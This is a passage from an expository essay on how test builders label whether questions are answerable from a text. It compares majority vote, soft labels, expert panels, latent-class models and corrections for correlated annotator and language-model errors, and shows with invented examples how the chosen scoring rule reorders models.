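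The best remedy is probably to ask annotators for their reasons, as Plank recommends. Written reasons can show differences that are lost in a score. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), annotators who thought an answer lacked only minor details tended to write that it was "somewhat correct", while those who saw a major gap immediately described what was missing.

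A lease annotator who writes "pets aren't mentioned anywhere" has made a mistake, which the builder can correct by showing her the clause and asking again. One who writes "it allows pets with consent, but doesn't say whether she has it" has found a real gap, and her vote should stand. The vote share after these corrections is a much better measure of ambiguity than the raw share. The builder pays for the extra writing and checking only on contested items.

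### A model must still respond

The other main objection is practical. When a customer asks about her blender, the model has to either answer the question or decline, even if only 60% of annotators judged it answerable.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski respond that a system should pass the uncertainty on, so that each application can decide how to handle it. Suppose a premature conclusion causes a loss of P and a needless abstention causes a loss of N. If the vote share p is the probability that an answer is warranted, the expected loss is (1 − p)P from answering and pN from abstaining, so the model should answer when p is greater than P/(P + N). With equal losses, the cut-off is 0.5 and the model should answer the blender question. If a premature conclusion is twice as harmful as a needless abstention, the cut-off is 0.67 and the model should abstain. Using the majority label amounts to assuming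 equal losses, while publishing the vote share lets a shop and a hospital apply different cut-offs to the same data.

The model could also answer "Yes, provided you haven't opened it" or ask "Is the box still sealed?" Either reply should satisfy all five annotators, because it uses the time limit that three of them relied on and addresses the condition that worried the other two. *Dis2Dis* (Staliunaite and Vlachos, 2025) proposes something similar for fact-checking. When people genuinely disagree about a claim, a model would rewrite it to spell out one interpretation that the evidence clearly supports, instead of forcing a verdict on the original wording.

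A test that always gives clarifying questions full credit would reward a model for hedging on every question. A builder can prevent this by giving them a fixed credit c, less than 1, and scoring other replies by expected agreement with the annotators. If p is the share of annotators who judged the question answerable, a definite answer earns p and a plain abstention earns 1 − p, so a clarifying question is the best response only when p lies between 1 − c and c. With c = 0.7, the model should ask about the blender, where answering would earn 0.6, but should answer directly when at least four of the five annotators found the policy sufficient.

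## Whether a contested item has a right answer

A model can avoid taking sides on the blender item by asking a clarifying question, but a builder who wants a single label has to choose. Expert adjudication and latent-class models assume that one side is right. On that view, the item is either answerable or unanswerable, and at least two of the five annotators made a mistake. Defenders of soft labels deny that every item has a right label, so they can say that none of the annotators was mistaken.

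Votes alone can't show whether a contested item has a right answer. A dispute caused by a mistake should usually end when careful people look at the same passage and hear each other's reasons, while a dispute between two reasonable readings should often continue.

### Expert verdicts on 139 answers

The closest test for answerability comes from Natural Questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues took 139 long answers, passages that an annotator had selected as containing enough to answer the question. Four experts, who had written the annotation guidelines, judged each passage separately and then met to agree on a verdict. They called a passage "correct" if it answered the question beyond reasonable doubt, "correct (but debatable)" if it would satisfy one reasonable person but leave another with a reasonable doubt, and "wrong" if there was no convincing evidence that it answered the question.

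They judged 59% of the long answers correct, 31% correct but debatable and 10% wrong. For short answers, the figures were 51%, 33% and 16%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues thought an annotator could justifiably either give a debatable answer or report no answer. So for nearly a third of these items, the people who wrote the rules would have accepted either label. They counted debatable answers as correct when they reported that 90% of the long answers were right, but a stricter dataset builder could report 59% from the same judgments.

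Another 24 annotators then looked for an answer to each question, making 25 judgements per question. When more than 80% of annotators found an answer, the experts had overwhelmingly accepted the selected passage. When fewer than 20% did, the experts had mostly rejected it. For questions between these extremes, debatable passages accounted for most of the disagreement.

Of the 122 passages with vote shares of at least 40%, the experts accepted 114 as correct or debatable, which is partly why the dataset uses its two-of-five rule. According to a footnote, 11 of the 17 passages with lower vote shares were wrong, but the paper's totals add up only if 11 were acceptable and six were wrong. The experts therefore accepted most of these passages too, although most annotators had reported no answer.

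These results don't fit the basic Dawid-Skene model. If annotators found a real answer 70% of the time, as in the lease example, the chance that fewer than ten out of 25 would find it is less than one in 1,000. Probably none of the 125 acceptable passages would then have a vote share below 40%. Even if annotators found only 60% of answers, we would expect about one such passage, not 11. The questions must differ in some way that the model ignores.

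The experts found 43 of the 139 passages debatable even though they saw only the question and the selected passage, with nothing to search for. Their doubts therefore can't come from some answers being harder to find. That difficulty may explain other disagreements, and GLAD and item response models can represent it while still assuming a true label.

Some annotators want more detail than others. One question asks where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle of the heart. Of the 25 annotators, 14 gave some version of "to the lungs" as the short answer, six chose longer phrases with more anatomical detail, and five decided that there was no adequate short answer. At least some of those five probably saw the answer "to the lungs" and judged it inadequate.

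A defender of true labels can point out that the experts agreed these answers were debatable. A panel could use "debatable" as a third label, and a latent-class model could include it as a third class. That would be sensible, but it would mean accepting that the original question of whether an item is answerable has no right answer for some items. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the experts had to reach a consensus and had written the guidelines together. Another panel might have drawn the line between "correct" and "debatable" elsewhere.

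The study is weaker evidence about questions that annotators call unanswerable. The sample included only questions for which a first annotator had found an answer, so missed answers are under-represented. A question that one in five annotators would consider answerable was only a quarter as likely to enter the sample as a question that four in five would. The experts also judged only the passage they were shown, so "wrong" doesn't mean that the page had no answer. In one published example, 13 of 25 annotators found an answer, but only four of them chose the passage that the experts judged.

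### Disputes that discussion can end

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had crowdworkers argue about contested items and let them conclude that a dispute was irresolvable. In one task, workers judged whether 40 short Amazon product reviews, on which earlier annotators had split three to two, were sarcastic. In the other, they judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. This second task is close to a sufficiency judgement, because workers had an official definition and were told not to make inferences from missing information.

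Workers first labelled the items alone. They then joined anonymous text chats in groups of three, with one member disagreeing with the other two. Some groups lost a member, which left one person on each side. After two rounds of discussion, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". The researchers counted a dispute as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

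In an analysis of 136 groups split two against one, about half ended with everyone accepting the original majority's label. In the rest, the workers either failed to agree or all accepted the dissenter's label, so discussion settled at least about half of the disputes. This may overstate how many were resolvable, because the researchers offered a 50-cent bonus when a whole group gave the correct response, which gave workers a reason to agree.

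Schaekermann and colleagues also modelled what predicted whether a group resolved its dispute, using data from 308 groups. The odds of resolution were about one-ninth as high when every member attributed the dispute to personal taste as when nobody did. They were just under a quarter as high when everyone blamed a fuzzy definition, and the same was true when everyone blamed contradictory evidence. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and a group that had just failed to agree may have been more likely to call the matter subjective.

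Disputes about sarcasm were no less likely to end in agreement than disputes about where somebody had lived, after allowing for the reasons workers gave. In the survey afterwards, workers on the place task said the definition had helped them agree, while those on the sarcasm task complained that they didn't have one.

A group can also agree on the wrong label. For 25 of the sentences about people and places, the researchers knew the correct answer, and workers were more accurate after discussing them. Two small comparison groups reconsidered their labels without discussion, one of them after seeing how others had voted, and neither improved detectably. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the reasons workers exchanged.

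Groups that blamed missing context were more likely to settle on the correct label, while those that felt they lacked expertise were less likely to. The first result is encouraging for answerability, because once a worker points out that a sentence doesn't mention where Pavarotti lived, everyone can work out the label from the instructions against guessing. More surprisingly, groups were more likely to agree, and to be correct, when one member wrote much more than another, so a dominant panellist isn't always a bad influence.

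Whether a contested item has a right answer therefore depends largely on whether the guidelines cover the point in dispute. The question about Priya's umbrella is answerable if they allow likely inferences and unanswerable if they forbid them. If the guidelines don't address the point, experts have no existing standard to apply and a latent-class model has no true label to recover, but a builder can give the item a right label by choosing one of these rules.

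### Annotators who reconsider their own labels

People sometimes give way in a discussion because they are tired or outnumbered. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates mistakes from reasonable differences without requiring anyone to agree. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of texts from ChaosNLI as "implies", "contradicts" or "neither". They could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence explaining each choice. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

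Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it later rejected their own explanation for it. In one pair, the first text says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as five or six cents, and the second that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought that the first text implied the second and another that it contradicted it, but both later rejected their own explanations. The only label left was "neither", because the first text gives no maximum price. So this three-way dispute did have a right answer, which was that the text didn't contain enough information.

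Many other disputes remained. The annotators had originally given the 500 items 878 different labels, counting each label once per item. Of these, 129 (15%) were errors, which left an average of 1.5 labels per item. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. If an item needs only one label, 378 of the original labels were extra, and the annotators removed about a third of those when they reconsidered.

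A stricter standard also counts a label as an error when fewer than two of the annotator's three colleagues accept any explanation for it. This leaves 642 labels with an alpha of 0.69 and removes 62% of the surplus. How much disagreement counts as error therefore depends heavily on whether the annotator or her colleagues make the final decision. She may stubbornly defend a mistake, and her colleagues may reject a valid label because only she noticed something.

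Annotators were most likely to stand by "neither", the judgement closest to "unanswerable". They still accepted 94% of their explanations for it, compared with 84% for "implies" and 82% for "contradicts". When explanations for "neither" failed, it was often only because colleagues rejected them. The strict reader of the umbrella sentence would probably also still say a month later that the text leaves the question open.

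Unpopular labels were often defensible too. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers had chosen them. The annotators themselves later judged only 35 of the 100 least popular labels to be errors. That is more than twice the overall error rate, so a low vote count is useful evidence of a mistake. But a builder who deleted all 100 would lose nearly two defensible labels for every error removed.

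These proportions describe items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and would be different for a whole test. They also vary by task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on human label variation, cites a finding that pure error explains less than a quarter of disagreements in two datasets where people rate or compare chatbot replies. Such ratings can depend more on taste than answers to a question about what a lease says.

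The annotators spent about 26 hours each on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of labour per item. That is about three times as much as five Natural Questions judgements take, so a builder would probably want to use the method only on contested items.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to ask whether the four annotators were all trying to identify the same true answer. They modelled the chance that one annotator would accept another's explanation and divided the variation among several sources. If some items were simply hard, most of the variation should be between items. If annotators had their own stable interpretations, particular pairs should consistently accept or reject each other's explanations.

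| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| **Who was judging** | 1.16 |
| **Which item it was** | 0.94 |
| **Particular pairings of author and judge** | 0.23 |
| **Who wrote the explanation** | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data favour individual truths, though they call this evidence, not proof. The case seems weaker than that. Large differences between judges are compatible with a single truth, since some people may be too strict. The pairings are harder to reconcile with a single truth, but they account for only a tenth of the variance in the table, and in four of the 16 pairings annotators are judging their own explanations, which they may treat more kindly.

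Another result from Chew and colleagues gives more support to soft labels. The odds that annotators rejected their own labels were about a third lower on items the researchers classed as ambiguous. If these items were merely difficult, we would expect annotators to find more mistakes when they looked again. However, the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, so the result may partly reflect how they defined ambiguity.

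### The label an annotator didn't choose

Most test builders make each annotator choose one label, even if she thinks either would be reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this forced choice. The alternative is to ask her for a response set, which contains every label she considers reasonable.

Suppose two annotators read the shop's returns policy, and one votes "answerable" and the other "unanswerable". At least four situations could produce these votes.

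| Labels the first annotator accepts | Labels the second annotator accepts | Who would accept a definite answer | Who would accept an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Unanswerable | First only | Second only |
| Answerable | Either | Both | First does not |
| Either | Unanswerable | Second does not | Both |
| Either | Either | Both | Both |

Only the top row shows a real conflict, where any label will seem wrong to somebody. In the second row, both annotators would accept "answerable", and in the third, both would accept "unanswerable". In the bottom row, they don't disagree, but happened to choose different labels because the form allowed only one. A tie-breaking expert who sees one vote on each side can't tell which of the four cases it is.

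More votes don't solve the problem. Let *a* be the share of annotators who accept only "answerable" and *b* the share who accept either label, and suppose that a proportion *f* of the second group choose "answerable" when forced. The vote share is then

p = a + fb.

The blender's vote share of 0.6 could mean that 60% of readers accept only "answerable" and 40% only "unanswerable". It could also mean that 20% accept only "answerable" and 80% accept either, with half of them choosing each label. An abstention would satisfy 40% of readers in the first case and 80% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the underlying response sets unless the options and instructions cover every combination of labels that an annotator might accept. Therefore, neither a soft label made from forced votes nor a majority label can distinguish the two cases.

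They also examined how this affects the choice of an automated judge, a language model that rates other systems' outputs in place of a person. In one task, eight models judged whether online comments were toxic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge and Mistral Small was seventh when measured against people's forced choices. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was best, and Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions about which comments to filter. In the final version of the paper, which covers 11 tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse.

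Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices from people, so they modelled the response sets in these comparisons by assuming that a certain proportion of those who chose one label would also have accepted the other. In an earlier version of the toxicity analysis, Sonnet was the best judge if nobody who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", but Mistral Small was best if at least 30% would have. The ranking can therefore reverse, but whether it does depends on how often real people accept both labels.

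*VariErr NLI* gives a rough idea, because its annotators were free to choose several labels. Four people each judged 500 items, giving 1,933 labels and 331 "I don't know" responses across 2,000 assessments. If they responded to every item, they gave more than one response in at most 13% of assessments, even though the items were known to be contentious. This suggests most people usually have a preferred label, at least when judging whether one text follows from another. They might have marked more labels if the researchers had asked for every reasonable one.

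Answerability has only two labels, so a builder can solve the problem by adding an "either" option and telling annotators to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. She should also offer a separate "I don't know", so that annotators who can't understand a medical report, for example, don't choose "either". If she already has forced votes, she can collect both forced and unforced responses on a small sample to estimate how people choose when forced. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, 100 items with both kinds of response were enough to select automated judges almost as well as full response sets did.

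An "either" option also makes it safer to accept both answering and abstaining on a contested item, a practice TyDi QA-WANA rejects. An annotator who overlooks the clause on pets will choose "unanswerable", not "either". If a builder accepts both responses only when most annotators choose "either", that annotator's mistake will not lead the builder to give credit for abstaining.

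## Whether annotators make their mistakes independently

If every annotator overlooks the pets clause in a tenant's lease, they will agree on the wrong label, and neither an "either" option nor a tie-breaking expert will correct it. Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model both treat such shared mistakes as rare. The jury theorem behind majority vote assumes that annotators err independently, and the Dawid-Skene formula multiplies the probabilities of their votes as though each vote were separate evidence.

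### What five votes are worth

The effective number of votes shows how much a panel loses when its members' errors coincide. For n annotators whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The correlation r between annotators' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when annotators always err on the same items. By a formula from survey statistics, an average of n correlated votes is as noisy as an average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. With r = 0.5, five votes are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent votes. Hiring more annotators barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

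Suppose five annotators are each right 80% of the time. On a random half of the items they judge independently, and on the other half they all give the same label, which is right 80% of the time. The correlation between any two annotators' errors is then 0.5. The majority is right on 87% of items, compared with 94% if they always judged independently. The accuracy of unanimous labels falls further, from 99.9% to 85%. Unanimous mistakes make up more than three-quarters of the wrong majority labels.

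A latent-class model can overestimate the accuracy of annotators who share a bias. For example, three of five annotators might have learned the task from a colleague who never reads the schedules at the back of a lease. Those three always give the same label, which is right 80% of the time, while the other two are each independently right 90% of the time. EM estimation measures errors against its own provisional labels, which follow the three who agree. It will therefore estimate their accuracy at 100% and that of the two better annotators at only 74%.

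Knowing the true error rates isn't enough either, because annotators may not make their mistakes independently. In the earlier lease example, one annotator found an answer and two did not, and the posterior was 0.48 when 40% of items were answerable. If the two who found nothing always vote alike, their votes should count as one, and the posterior should be 0.75. The label then changes to "answerable", and the reply "The lease doesn't say" becomes a needless abstention.

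### Why people make the same mistakes

Annotators who follow the same guidelines share any mistakes those guidelines cause. For example, the Natural Questions rule about answers spread over more than one paragraph could lead a whole panel to the same questionable label. Training has a similar effect, because annotators who take the same qualifying quiz learn any mistakes in its answer key. Time limits probably matter too, since annotators in a hurry will tend to read the opening pages of a lease and skip the same schedules.

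Annotators can also make the same error because some answers are hard for anyone to find. If half of the items were answerable and five annotators erred independently at the rates in the lease example, they would be wrong on only 0.3% of the items they unanimously called unanswerable. Asai and Choi found a rate of 8% in Natural Questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives a rough estimate of how independent human annotators' mistakes are. Ten labels drawn at random from the 100 for each ChaosNLI item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the task. This probably overstates the independence of real panels. Random draws leave out the effects of annotators training together, and because the reference label is the majority choice of the same 100 people, a bias that most of them share doesn't count as an error.

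### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models now supply many answerability labels, as Gemini did for Joren and colleagues. Different companies' models learn from overlapping text, have similar designs and often receive the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists shared training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions among the possible reasons models make the same errors, but its data cannot separate these causes.

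The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, against 33% expected from random wrong choices. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers, so better models may not be more independent annotators. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

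Answerability has only two labels, so two annotators who are both wrong about an item must agree. The important measure is therefore how often they are wrong on the same items. Kohli measured this for nine models from seven companies, using ChaosNLI's text-inference tasks. Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement with 32 models in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops.

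| | Votes per item | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| **People** (Kohli's estimate) | 10 | 4.0 to 5.8 |
| **Language models** (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| **Language models** (Li and colleagues) | 32 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| **Language models** (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 2.6 |

Of 1,000 items from one of the three tasks, all nine of Kohli's models were wrong on the same 51. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case on average. Some of these errors may be defensible minority readings, since the reference is again a majority of 100 people. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the prompt made no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

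Using more models doesn't produce good soft labels either. Li and colleagues compared the label shares from their 32 models with the spread of human opinion on each item. The models' shares were about as accurate as those from two to four randomly chosen people.

### Learning from patterns of agreement

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) uses "higher-order information" to combine models' answers. First-order information is each model's accuracy. Second-order information is how often each pair of models gives the same answer, and measuring it doesn't require an answer key.

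If errors are independent and a model is right with probability x on yes/no questions, the best weight for its vote is ln(x/(1 − x)). A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. Two models with accuracies x and y should agree with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), so Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies by finding the values that best fit the agreement rates of all the pairs. Their other main method, inverse surprising popularity, subtracts from each answer's vote count the votes expected if the other models had answered differently.

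The table shows results for four fairly strong models, each from a different family, on choosing the better of two chatbot replies, answering multiple-choice questions and predicting whether mothers in India would listen to a health message.

| | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Inverse surprising popularity | Weights from agreement rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot replies** | 72.2% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
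| **Multiple choice** | 89.3% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| **Health messages** | 85.2% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

Ai and colleagues tried 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models on each task. Weights derived from agreement rates beat majority vote and Dawid-Skene in 47 of the 48 cases. The gain over Dawid-Skene was often below one percentage point. Even a small gain is worthwhile, though, because the method needs no labels and runs in seconds.

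The method does not correct for shared errors, however. Its main theorems assume that models err independently given the correct answer, and an extension relaxes this only to let some questions be harder than others. Models that make the same mistakes agree more often, so the method overestimates their accuracy, and it would also fail on the trio who skip the schedules. Ai and colleagues also tested it on 13,886 multiple-choice questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. It was right on only 24.8% of them, compared with 17.2% for majority vote.

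*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) accounts for dependence by adding a number for each pair of annotators to a latent-class model. The number is positive if the two tend to vote "yes" together more often than their individual rates would predict, and it can differ with the true label. If annotators agree closely when a passage contains the answer and disagree more when it doesn't, close agreement is itself evidence that the passage contains the answer.

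In one of their tests, which is close to answerability, six language models judged whether a Wikipedia passage contained a sentence answering a question, on about 3,000 items. Majority vote was right 80% of the time, and a weighted vote that assumed independence was right 82% of the time. Adding the pair terms raised accuracy to 88%, and letting them vary with the true label raised it to 90%. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that in some cases, a rule that assumes independence keeps getting a fixed share of items wrong however many annotators vote, even though each annotator is better than chance. This happens when annotators sometimes all choose the wrong label together and the rule counts their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

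Kohli is more pessimistic about aggregation methods more complex than majority vote. With the nine models, Dawid-Skene did worse than majority vote on one task (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another. Even weights based on the correct answers recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. But Kohli did not test a model whose pair terms vary with the true label, so the two results are compatible.

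The pair terms require a lot of data. Six annotators form 15 pairs, so the fullest version has 43 unknowns, compared with 13 for Dawid-Skene. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted this version to as many as 2,500 unlabelled passages. Fitting it is feasible when the same six language models label every item, but a pool of 50 crowdworkers has 1,225 pairs, most of which will have few items in common. No model of this kind can identify a bias that every annotator shares on the same items, because the resulting votes look like correct ones. Ahn gives the same warning about combining language models' ratings.

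### When an automatic label agrees with the majority

Builders often justify an automatic label by showing that it agrees with people's judgments. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) is a strong example. It tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the game Minecraft, including 300 about features added after the date of the documents the models could search. A language model then classified each response to an unanswerable question as an abstention, an attempted answer or a denial that the feature exists.

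Three annotators classified 70 of the responses, and the judge matched their majority on 96% of these. The judge's kappa with individual annotators averaged 0.74, compared with 0.57 between annotators.

This is good evidence that the judge applied the annotators' shared standard consistently, but not that the standard was right. Suppose everyone has learned the same standard, the judge applies it perfectly, and each annotator departs from it at random on 15% of items. The judge will agree with each annotator 85% of the time and with the majority of three 94% of the time, while two annotators will agree only 74.5% of the time. These figures are the same whether the standard is wrong on 1% of items or 30%. Thakur and colleagues' annotators were classmates of the first author and worked from the same written guidelines, so they probably shared a standard.

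The choice of standard matters for these responses. One model replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game", although the game had added it after the cut-off date. Thakur and colleagues don't count this as a correct abstention, because the model denied something it couldn't check. Counting denials as abstentions would have raised the average rate of correct abstention after one search from 56.4% to 70.2%. Agreement doesn't show which rule is better. When Thakur and colleagues merged the two categories, kappa was 0.82 between the judge and annotators and 0.67 among annotators, so the lenient rule would have looked at least as well supported.

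The direction of disagreements can reveal a bias that an overall agreement rate does not show. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, studied whether a model takes its answers from the supplied passages or from memory. They replaced a value in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. The answer was automatically labelled "from the passages" if the model gave the false value and "from memory" if it gave the original.

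Three annotators then judged the source of each answer without seeing the label. Their majority agreed with the label on 96 of 116 items. On 18 of the other 20, the label was "from the passages" and the majority said "from memory". If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would happen about once in 2,500 times. In 15 of the 18 cases, the answer repeated the false value but included a comment that it looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues think that annotators saw a plainly false answer and attributed it to the model's memory, even though it came from the passage.

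If that explanation is right, the majority was wrong and more annotators of the same kind would not have helped. But a one-sided pattern of disagreement doesn't show whether the annotators or the labels are wrong. In an earlier round, annotators disagreed with the label on 18 of 97 items, and 15 of those disagreements came from a flaw in the automatic procedure, which had changed the passages but not their titles. A builder should count how many disagreements run each way and read the items on the larger side. The study concerns the source of an answer, not answerability, but the same check would work for sufficiency judgements.

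### Mixed panels and audits

One possible remedy is a mixed panel of people with different training or models from different companies, but the evidence on mixing companies is disappointing. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the full panel beat each individual judge. But Kohli found only a small difference (0.44 against 0.39), and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies.

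Diversity can also cost accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relevant formula. If two annotators wrongly call unanswerable items answerable at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both do so on the same item with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two annotators each have a 10% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they both mislabel 3.7% of unanswerable items. Replacing one of them with an annotator whose errors are less correlated (0.2) but more frequent (20%) raises this to 4.4%. Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from mixing model families when they read verdicts from models' internal activity. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% or rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, depending on the method.

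Choosing panel members by their measured errors works better than choosing them by brand. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and swapped at most two members for weaker models that made different errors. The swaps made the panels more diverse and slightly more accurate, but choosing them requires some trusted labels.

An expert audit can supply those labels, and it should include unanimous items. In Kohli's main experiment, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. The majority was wrong on 36.9% of the contested items, so an expert will still find about four times as many mistakes per hour by checking those. A sensible plan is to send her a random sample of unanimous items and as many contested ones as the rest of the budget allows. If she checks 100 unanimous items and finds no mistakes, the error rate among the rest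 is probably below 3%.

If the expert finds nine mistakes, she has corrected only nine labels, and hundreds of similar mistakes may remain in a large test. The audit is most useful when the mistakes have a common cause that the builder can search for, such as answers that appear only in a schedule. The expert should label the sample without seeing the votes, and she shouldn't be the person who trained the annotators, since she would probably repeat any mistake she had taught them.

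## The same votes and the same models scored under each rule

An audit can correct labels that are plainly wrong, but two test builders who have the same votes and accept all of them can still publish very different scores for the same model. In this invented example, a test has 100 items, each with five sufficiency judgements.

| "Answerable" votes out of five | Five | Three | Two | One | None |
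|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of items** | 40 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

Three hypothetical models are scored on the same items. Model E (eager) answers every item that at least one annotator voted "answerable", model M answers those with three or more such votes, and model C (cautious) answers only the 40 with all five. Each model abstains on the rest. The models have no access to the votes and make no reading errors, so their only mistakes are premature conclusions and needless abstentions. A model's score is the percentage of items it handles correctly.

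### Three models under five rules

Majority vote labels 50 items answerable. M answers exactly those and scores 100. C abstains needlessly on the ten items with three votes and scores 90. E draws 25 premature conclusions and scores 75.

The two-of-five rule from Natural Questions adds the 15 items with two votes, for a total of 65. E now makes ten mistakes and scores 90, M scores 85, and C scores 75. E and C have swapped scores, though their responses are the same as before.

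Suppose the builder instead sends the 35 contested items to an expert panel. The experts find 8 of the 10 three-vote items answerable, 6 of the 15 two-vote items and 1 of the 10 one-vote items. E then scores 80, M 91 and C 85.

For the Dawid-Skene model, the builder uses the error rates from the lease example (annotators find 70% of answers and report one 5% of the time when there is none) and assumes that half of the items are answerable. The posterior probability that an item is answerable is 0.12 with one vote, 0.86 with two and over 0.99 with three. The model therefore produces the same labels and scores as the two-of-five rule.

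The builder can also use the posterior as partial credit instead of assigning labels, so that answering a two-vote item earns 0.86 and abstaining earns 0.14. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *STABLEVAL* for comparing AI systems and call it posterior expected credit. Under this rule, model E scores 89, M scores 86 and C scores 76.

Finally, the builder can score by expected agreement with the vote shares. Every model gets 65 points from the unanimous items. On the contested items, E gets 0.6 points for each three-vote item, 0.4 for each two-vote item and 0.2 for each one-vote item. That adds 14 points, for a total of 79. M's total is 88 and C's is 86.

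| Scoring rule | E | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | 75 | 100 | 90 |
| **Expert adjudication** | 80 | 91 | 85 |
| **Agreement with vote shares** | 79 | 88 | 86 |
| **Two of five, or Dawid-Skene labels** | 90 | 85 | 75 |
| **Dawid-Skene posterior as credit** | 89 | 86 | 76 |

E and C behave identically on the 65 unanimous items. On the other 35, E always answers and C always abstains, so E scores higher if at least 18 of them are labeled answerable. Majority vote labels 10 of them answerable, the experts 15, and the two-of-five rule 25.

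M's perfect score under majority vote shows only that M and the rule use the same cutoff for answerability. Because M gives the majority label on every item, its 88 under vote shares is also the highest score any model could get. A reader who compared the 88 with the 100 might wrongly think M did worse under vote shares.

The kinds of mistake change along with the scores.

| Labels | Answerable items | E | M | C |
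|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | 50 | 25 premature | none | 10 needless |
| **Two of five, or Dawid-Skene** | 65 | 10 premature | 15 needless | 25 needless |
| **Expert adjudication** | 55 | 20 premature | 2 premature, 7 needless | 15 needless |

Under majority vote, model C withholds one in five available answers. Under the two-of-five rule, it withholds 38% of available answers, and its developer might reasonably decide that it needs retraining.

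The Dawid-Skene scores depend heavily on the borrowed error rates, which fit these votes poorly. If annotators found only 70% of answers, all five would find the answer on just 17% of answerable items, yet 40 of the 100 items here have five "answerable" votes. If the builder instead fits a single error-rate table for all the annotators to these votes, starting from the vote shares, the EM algorithm converges on error rates under which annotators never miss an answer and invent one 23% of the time. Only the 40 items with five "answerable" votes then count as answerable, so C scores 100, M 90 and E 65. The same method can therefore put E first or last, depending on where its error rates come from. It is implausible that annotators never miss an answer, at least in long documents, so the builder should have an expert check some contested items before using either set of rates.

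Scores can also change depending on which annotators vote. Bonagiri and colleagues call a ranking of systems stable if it stays the same when the builder uses only some of the annotators. They argue that majority vote is vulnerable because removing one annotator can flip any label decided by a single vote. If the builder of the invented test had only three of the five votes for each item, chosen at random, each of the 25 labels decided by a single vote would flip 30% of the time, and M's average score would fall from 100 to 92.5. But E would overtake C less than 1% of the time, so for these two models the choice of rule matters far more than which annotators voted.

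On real data, Bonagiri and colleagues found that posterior credit gave the most stable rankings and majority vote the least stable on a set of chatbot responses where annotators were unanimous only 17% of the time. On a set about abusive conversations, where annotators were unanimous 78% of the time, every method ranked the systems identically. In simulations with known true labels, however, ordinary Dawid-Skene labels came closer to the truth than posterior credit did, so the most stable scores may not be the most accurate.

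### One item with two votes

Suppose the sentence about Priya's umbrella is one of the 15 items with two votes. When asked whether it was raining, E replies "Yes", while M and C reply "The text doesn't say".

| Rule | "Yes" | "The text doesn't say" |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | Premature conclusion (0) | Correct abstention (1) |
| **Two of five** | Warranted answer (1) | Needless abstention (0) |
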